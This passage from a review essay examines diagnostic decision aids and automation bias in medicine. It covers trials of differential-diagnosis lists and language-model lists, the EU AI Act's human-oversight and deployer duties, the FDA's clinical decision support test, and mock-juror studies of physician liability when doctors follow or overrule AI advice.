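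A list of alternative diagnoses cannot make up for findings that nobody has collected. A vignette supplies all the relevant findings at once, while an emergency physician has to gather them from several patients between interruptions. An aid that helps take the history might therefore improve diagnosis more than a list does. *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With a Digital Health History Device* tested such an aid with 101 outpatients. On average, 79.3% of the differential diagnoses were correct with the device and 70.5% without it. The study reports a significant difference, but the scores varied so much that a simple comparison of the two groups gives a margin of error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 8.8-point difference.

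The Bern trial could also have missed a modest benefit. To check their outcome measure, the researchers had specialists review the records of 100 patients. The specialists found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients with a diagnostic quality risk and 4% of the others. If the 54% figure holds for the whole trial, about 10% of all patients had both a recorded risk and a missed chance. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of five percentage points, so the list would have had to prevent about half of these cases for the trial to detect a benefit.

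Such a large effect is unlikely, because a list helps only if several steps all succeed. Suppose physicians overlook the right diagnosis in 10% of patients, the list contains it in 80% of those cases, physicians pursue it in half of the cases where it is listed, and the available tests confirm it in 70% of the cases they pursue. The list then corrects 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 2.8% of diagnoses. Even if every correction prevented a recorded risk, detecting the effect would take about 5,600 patients, more than four times as many as in the trial.

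### Early or late in the diagnosis

Sibbald and colleagues tested whether the timing of Isabel's use matters, with 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising physicians in Canada. Each participant diagnosed 16 written cases, the eight easiest and the eight hardest from a set of 36 used in an earlier study. A randomly chosen half used Isabel when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the others used it after reading the full case.

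| Cases in which the participant's list included the right diagnosis | Early use | Late use |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 12% | 11% |
| Main complaint and Isabel | 19% | |
| Full case | 25% | 21% |
| Full case and late use of Isabel | | 30% |

Participants who used Isabel early ended with longer lists (an average of 7.1 diagnoses, against 6.2), but those who used it late more often had the right diagnosis on theirs. The late group's gain may overstate Isabel's effect, because nobody reviewed the full case a second time without it.

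Early use of Isabel seems to have helped mainly students. After reading the full case, students who had already used it listed the right diagnosis in 24% of cases, compared with 13% for students who had not yet used it. Among practising physicians, the figure was 25% in both groups, and late use then raised it to 30%.

In this experiment, early use produced longer lists and late use produced more accurate ones, although Hautz and colleagues cite it as evidence that early use produces better lists. The Bern residents used Isabel after taking the history and examining the patient, the stage Sibbald and colleagues call late, so poor timing is not an obvious explanation for the trial's result.

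Research with general practitioners suggests the opposite. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, Kostopoulou and colleagues describe a British trial with simulated patients. GPs who saw a list before asking any questions were more accurate than those without one, by six percentage points according to Sibbald and colleagues. GPs who saw a list after giving a diagnosis could change their answer, but they did no better than those without one. The team later found that early suggestions also improved accuracy in Greece.

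Sibbald and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the results. Their participants revised a list, while the British GPs had to revise a single diagnosis, and someone who has named one disease may be reluctant to change it. If this is right, a hospital that asks physicians for an independent first answer should ask for several possibilities, but none of the experiments reviewed here compared asking for one diagnosis with asking for several.

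A list can also make a physician more confident in a wrong diagnosis if it includes that diagnosis. Some physicians who tried Isabel in simulated emergency triage thought its lists could reduce bias, while others thought they could introduce it, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Electronic diagnostic support in emergency physician triage* (2022).

### Lists from language models

A language model can also produce a list of diagnoses. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, compared two language models with DXplain, a diagnosis generator that dates from the 1980s, on 36 difficult, unpublished cases. Without laboratory results, DXplain listed the right diagnosis in 20 cases and the language models in 15 and 14, a difference that was not statistically significant. Newer language models may well do better.

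The systems tended to miss different cases. UCSF CODEX's *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* reports that the language models listed the right diagnosis in six of the nine cases that DXplain missed. Combining the systems' lists would therefore include the right diagnosis in more cases, but each list had up to 25 entries, so the physician would have much more to read.

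A good list helps only if it influences the physician's decision. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4's list of five diagnoses may account for only part of the higher scores, because physicians also received evidence and could discuss the case.

To measure the effect of the list itself, researchers could randomly assign physicians to see either GPT-4's top diagnosis or its top five, with the same amount of explanation. They should include cases where the first diagnosis is wrong and a later one is right, because a list could help most in those cases.

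### Ranking, length and cost

A ranked list works like a single recommendation if the physician reads only the first entry. Suppose the right diagnosis comes first in 40% of cases and lower down in another 30%. In that 30%, a physician who stops at the first entry doesn't see the right diagnosis on the list, and the wrong one at the top may anchor her judgement.

Many accuracy scores for diagnostic lists don't measure which entries physicians read and investigate. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a study of the language model AMIE, specialists scored lists from 1 to 5 by how close they came to the final diagnosis. A list that included the right diagnosis got a 5, wherever the diagnosis appeared in it. Researchers therefore need to record physicians' use of the list separately.

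Designers could group diagnoses by how dangerous they are, or list them alphabetically, so that no single disease looks like the answer, but physicians would then take longer to find the likely ones. Even physicians who read the whole list may judge the alternatives more harshly than the first entry, as some pilots did when they compared their own routes with the computer's.

Richard, Mayag and colleagues (2020), in *What does it mean to provide decision support*, favour a different way of widening physicians' judgement in everyday consultations, which is to give them the patient data they need when they need it. They criticise the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a computer gives recommendations for physicians to follow. Designers could combine their proposal with a list of alternatives by showing, next to each diagnosis, the findings in the patient's record that count for and against it.

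Longer lists take more time. In the Canadian experiment, participants spent an average of 89 seconds per case on Isabel when they used it early and 189 seconds when they used it late. At 189 seconds per case, a physician who sees 20 patients in a shift would spend about an hour on lists. Using lists only for puzzling patients would save most of this time, but physicians who settle on a diagnosis too early (premature closure) would not find the patient puzzling, and so would not consult a list.

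Listing unlikely diagnoses can also lead to unnecessary tests. Suppose a list adds three diseases, each of which the patient has a 1% chance of having, and the physician tests for all of them. If the tests never miss a disease but give a false alarm in 5% of people without it, 100 patients will have 300 tests, which will find about three cases of disease and give about 15 false alarms. Testing may be worthwhile for a treatable emergency, but seldom for a mild illness that would get better anyway.

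There is little evidence so far that lists cause much extra testing. In the simulated cases, doctors and students added an inappropriate test in only seven of 751 attempts after using Isabel, though they also dropped some important tests. The Bern trial found no significant difference in scans, laboratory tests or costs. However, a list that hardly changes physicians' thinking is unlikely to change their testing much, and a more persuasive list could increase both the benefits and the harms.

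### Offering more than one treatment

Lists can also influence treatment choice. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In each case, physicians could keep the current plan or choose an alternative with an anti-inflammatory drug. A random half saw one alternative per case, and the rest saw two or more.

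The first patient had hip pain, and the current plan was referral to a surgeon. The alternatives added an anti-inflammatory drug to the referral. The second patient had back pain and had asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. An alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when they saw one and in 62% when they saw at least two (adjusted odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.30).

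| Share choosing an alternative | One offered | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% | | |
| Back pain | 30.5% | 55.2% | 58.8% | 55.2% |
| Expected if physicians chose at random | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% |

The share of decisions in which physicians chose an alternative did not keep rising with three and four alternatives, whereas random picking would have made it rise with each one added. Each of these groups made only 67 or 68 decisions, so the margin of error is about 12 points and a modest further rise is possible.

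Altinger and colleagues argue that physicians' preferences are unlikely to explain the result, because the software drew the drugs at random from a longer list. Random selection made the groups comparable, but a physician who sees two drugs still has a better chance of finding one she likes. The researchers suggest instead that several similar options may look like a recommendation. They cite an experiment in which physicians chose aggressive treatments 11 percentage points less often when the screen grouped those treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately.

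The result contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, whose hip case the new trial updated. In the 1995 experiment, the share of physicians who chose an alternative fell from 47% to 28% when a second drug was available. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that a harder choice made physicians stay with the current plan. Because the two studies found opposite effects, designers cannot assume that a second option always has the same effect on physicians' choices.

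RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) reproduces a press release that describes the physicians' choices as better care decisions. The trial measured influence on those choices, not their quality, because the researchers designed the cases so that either plan was reasonable and told physicians there was no single right answer. The longer lists also did not offer a wider range of treatments, since every added option was another anti-inflammatory drug and the researchers left out alternatives such as exercise.

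To test judgement, researchers would need some patients who should receive an anti-inflammatory drug and some who should not, such as those with kidney disease, for whom it can be dangerous. Suppose that when the drug is the only alternative listed, physicians choose it for 44% of suitable patients and 20% of unsuitable ones. If a longer list raises these figures to 62% and 38%, physicians are choosing the drug more often but are no better at deciding who should get it. If the rate rises to 62% for suitable patients and stays at 20% for unsuitable ones, that would be evidence of better judgement.

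## Law and liability: rules on independent judgement

In the United States, whether software offers a list or a single recommendation can help determine whether it counts as a medical device. US and European Union regulators refer to automation bias by name, but their rules mostly bind the companies that make decision aids and the hospitals that use them. Physicians face separate pressure from malpractice law, under which a court can hold them liable if unreasonable care harms a patient.

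### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its main obligations on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people overseeing it to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

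- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since the trained physicians in Lahore still followed a chatbot's errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the conditions of its use. A provider that explains the bias in a manual still can't control how many patients a physician sees in an hour.

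A hospital that uses the system is a deployer and has duties of its own. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The article leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources and does not mention time for oversight, although "necessary support" could be read to include it.

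Neither article requires a physician to reach her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A hospital can comply with Article 14 even if its physicians accept almost every recommendation, provided they can refuse. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

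Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, under-reliance was the more common problem, since officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts.

### Which medical systems it covers, and when

The high-risk rules cover AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, including medical devices, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A medical device falls under them if an outside body must assess it before sale, which EU device law generally requires for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The rules therefore probably cover polyp detectors and mammography systems. They may not cover a general chatbot that a physician consults on her own initiative, because the classification depends largely on its maker's intended purpose. Annex III of the Act separately lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

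None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to start (National Law Review). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm CMS. The deployers' duties follow the same timetable (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*).

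### The US test of independent review

US law uses independent judgement to decide which software escapes device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
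3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails the test is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device. Mammography and colonoscopy aids always fail because they analyse images. Drug-interaction alerts usually pass, and a diagnosis generator that works from typed symptoms can pass too.

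The third criterion resembles the distinction between aids that widen judgement and aids that replace it. The FDA interprets the criterion as covering software that informs a professional's judgement but is not meant to "replace or direct" it. The agency explained this view in September 2022 and revised it in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a three-week-old version on 29 January. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the older text in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) and the current one in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

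| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Counts against both support for judgement and independent review, and may be more likely with a single output than a list | Counts only against independent review, with no comparison between single outputs and lists |
| Urgent decisions | Software fails because it does not merely support judgement | Software fails because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review |
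| A single recommendation | Software fails | Software still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |

The change on urgent decisions makes little practical difference, because software has to meet all four criteria. Software that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack over several years may escape enforcement, but software that predicts it for the next 24 hours will not.

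The change on single recommendations matters more. In 2022, the FDA warned about "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". It now accepts, for example, that a program may name just one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But a program that is wrong may also rate the correct diagnosis as highly improbable. If the chatbot in the Lahore trial had offered ALS as the only plausible diagnosis, a physician would have had even less reason to think of myasthenia gravis. The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will decide when only one option is appropriate.

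The older rule may not have protected patients much either, because the list of diagnoses in the Bern trial made no measurable difference. A rule that favours lists could also encourage companies to add weak alternatives to a good recommendation just to avoid regulation.

The test of independent review is whether the software lets physicians review its recommendations independently, regardless of whether they do. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used to develop it and how well it performed in clinical studies. It also wants the software to point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. This gives physicians something to check, but experiments show that people often accept wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. The FDA says companies may sometimes need to test usability. A stronger test would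 include wrong recommendations and count how many physicians notice them.

### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

A physician who reviews the evidence and disagrees with the AI may be in a worse position in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on research on this risk in November 2026. The main study, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

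Bernstein's team gave more than 1,300 members of the public a description of one of two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. Participants were asked only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the researchers randomly assigned participants within each case to one of five versions, which differed in whether there was an AI, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate.

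For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

When the AI had found the lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient's family. If the groups were similar in size, each had about 130 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 12 percentage points. The 17-point increase when the AI found the bleed is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point fall when it missed the bleed could be. Disagreeing with the AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defence, but agreeing with it did not clearly help unless participants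 also learned the AI's error rate.

Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is perfect until told otherwise. Error rates will not always help the defence, however. If only one alarm in 20 were false, the patient's lawyer would cite that rate against the radiologist.

The jurors' reaction may also be partly reasonable. A radiologist who misses a bleed after an AI has flagged it had more information than one working without AI, and the AI's finding suggests that the bleed was visible. If the AI missed it too, the case was probably harder. The study shows that an AI's opinion affects how people assign blame, but it can't show how much of this effect is unfair.

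### Blame for following wrong advice

In Bernstein's cases, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, also examined physicians who followed bad advice. In each of their scenarios, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or five times that dose to a physician treating a patient with ovarian cancer. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the chosen dose harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

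Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new groups in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not on juries. The table lists the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

| | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
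|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356 people) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, repeat (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group judged the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although two of the differences in the German groups were not statistically significant. Participants put less blame on physicians who had harmed a patient by following the AI's advice than on those who had harmed a patient by rejecting it.

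Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the earlier US finding has held up over time. The effect was in the same direction in the repeat, but only about a third of its original size. AI support raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in the repeat. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and excluded different shares of them, so the cause is uncertain.

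All these studies used short written cases. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Courts have decided few cases about AI so far, so the experiments are the best available evidence of how juries might react.

### How liability can reward deference

Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is normal but the AI has flagged it. If she clears the scan and is wrong, she may be sued, and the AI's flag makes her more likely to lose. If she orders another scan and it proves unnecessary, the patient bears the worry and inconvenience, someone else usually pays, and a lawsuit is unlikely. She therefore has a personal reason to follow the AI even when her judgement is sound.

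As a rough estimate of this pressure, suppose fear of a lawsuit leads her to order another scan whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is at least 4%. If her risk of losing a suit rises in line with the jurors' votes, from 56% to 73%, the same fear would lower that threshold to about 3%. Of every 100 patients with a 3% chance of a bleed, 97 would have an extra scan that finds no bleed. The AI's alarm may also be a good medical reason to look again, but her estimate of the chance of a bleed should already account for it.

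Liability mainly pressures physicians to follow the AI's alarms. When the AI finds nothing, agreeing with it gives a physician little legal protection, so liability is less likely to cause the omission errors that British readers made when software left a cancer unmarked. The pressure to follow alarms could even reduce under-reliance, but it applies whether or not the physician had a good reason to disagree, because only the disagreements that end badly reach a court.

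Regulators and courts can therefore encourage opposite behaviour. A hospital may train its radiologists to question the AI, in line with Article 14, while its lawyers advise them to follow up every alarm.

A later experiment by the same group suggests that a hospital can reduce the conflict by having radiologists read a scan before the AI's alarm as well as after it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors read about the brain bleed, which the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the alarm, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

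This fits the practice of asking physicians for an independent answer first, but the two versions differed in the number of readings as well as their order. Jurors may simply have valued the extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after the alarm, would separate the two explanations.

### What people are accountable for

Liability might make physicians more careful, and some research on automation bias supports this. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people by 1996, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. In the better-known experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students worked on a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. The researchers told different groups of students they would have to justify different aspects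 of their performance.

Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for a narrower part of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. This makes sense, because checking the evidence can make a decision more accurate but takes time, so people who are accountable for speed have a reason to skip it.

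The result may not carry over fully to experts. Mosier and colleagues tried to make professional pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their passengers. Physicians may feel the same about their patients. A lawsuit also comes years after the decision, if at all, whereas the students expected to explain themselves soon.

The experiment still helps explain the problem with the incentives the mock jurors created. If jurors blame a physician more for the same mistake because she disagreed with a computer, they are holding her accountable partly for agreeing with it, not just for the accuracy of her decision. Penda's ranking of officers by their unresolved alerts had a similar weakness. To catch careless agreement as well as careless disagreement, a hospital could instead review a random sample of cases, including some in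 which the physician agreed with the AI, and check whether the evidence supported each decision.

### Time, information and authority to disagree

Oversight can fail even when the overseer is careful. The economist Johannes Walter warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that many people wrongly see human oversight as a solution to all of AI's problems. According to Tech Policy Press, legal scholars have pointed out that in public administration, an official can be formally responsible for a decision that a machine makes in practice.

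To disagree well, a physician needs, among other things, time to look at the evidence. The FDA recognizes this by excluding urgent decisions, because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the recommendation. The EU's articles contain no such limit. Suppose a radiologist reads 60 scans a day, the AI flags six of them, and a second look takes three minutes. She needs 18 extra minutes, which a hospital can plan for. If the AI flags half of the scans, she needs an hour and a half, and the second look is likely to become a formality.

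A pathologist also needs information the AI didn't have, or a way to check what it used. If she sees only a score, she can overrule it but has little basis for doing so. The authority to disagree has to be practical as well as formal. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to a supervisor, a busy physician will reject fewer of them. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, recommends making disagreement easy and requiring physicians to confirm AI recommendations explicitly before they enter the medical record. Gitau also wants hospitals to maintain pathologists' own skills.

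Without these conditions, a duty to oversee can mainly shift blame onto physicians. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the hospitals that adopt it or the regulators. Physicians get this blame even though the hospital decides how much time they have and the company decides what they see.

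In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that would protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Complete protection would remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but it could also remove a reason to check its advice. A narrower law could protect physicians, whatever the outcome, if they recorded their own assessment and the finding that led them to accept or reject the AI's. Nobody appears to have tested how such a rule would affect physicians' decisions.

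### The case for keeping the duty

Lawmakers may have reason to keep the duty of oversight even if physicians often oversee AI badly and some systems are more accurate than they are. Article 14 gives physicians the ability to overrule the AI but does not require them to do so often, so they can accept nearly all the advice of a very accurate system. A physician who is a poor judge of most diagnoses can still notice that the AI has cited a test the patient never had, or that it has received another patient's record.

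The duty also gives physicians an argument for better working conditions. Because Article 26 requires authority and support, a radiologist with no time to review alarms can tell her hospital that it is breaking the law. If the law let the software decide alone, hospitals would have less reason to pay for training, second readings or practice without the aid. Those costs might be hard to justify while the system works well, but if it failed, physicians would need a long time to rebuild the skills they had lost.

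Patients benefit too, because someone who knows their case has to be able to explain the decision. A company can report how often its system is right, but a patient who objects to a treatment needs someone who can consider the objection and change the plan.

These arguments are weaker where a human check has been shown to make decisions worse. In such cases, it may be better to oversee the system by auditing its results and to stop using it when they deteriorate, while physicians review only the cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Article 14 leaves some room for this, because it requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.
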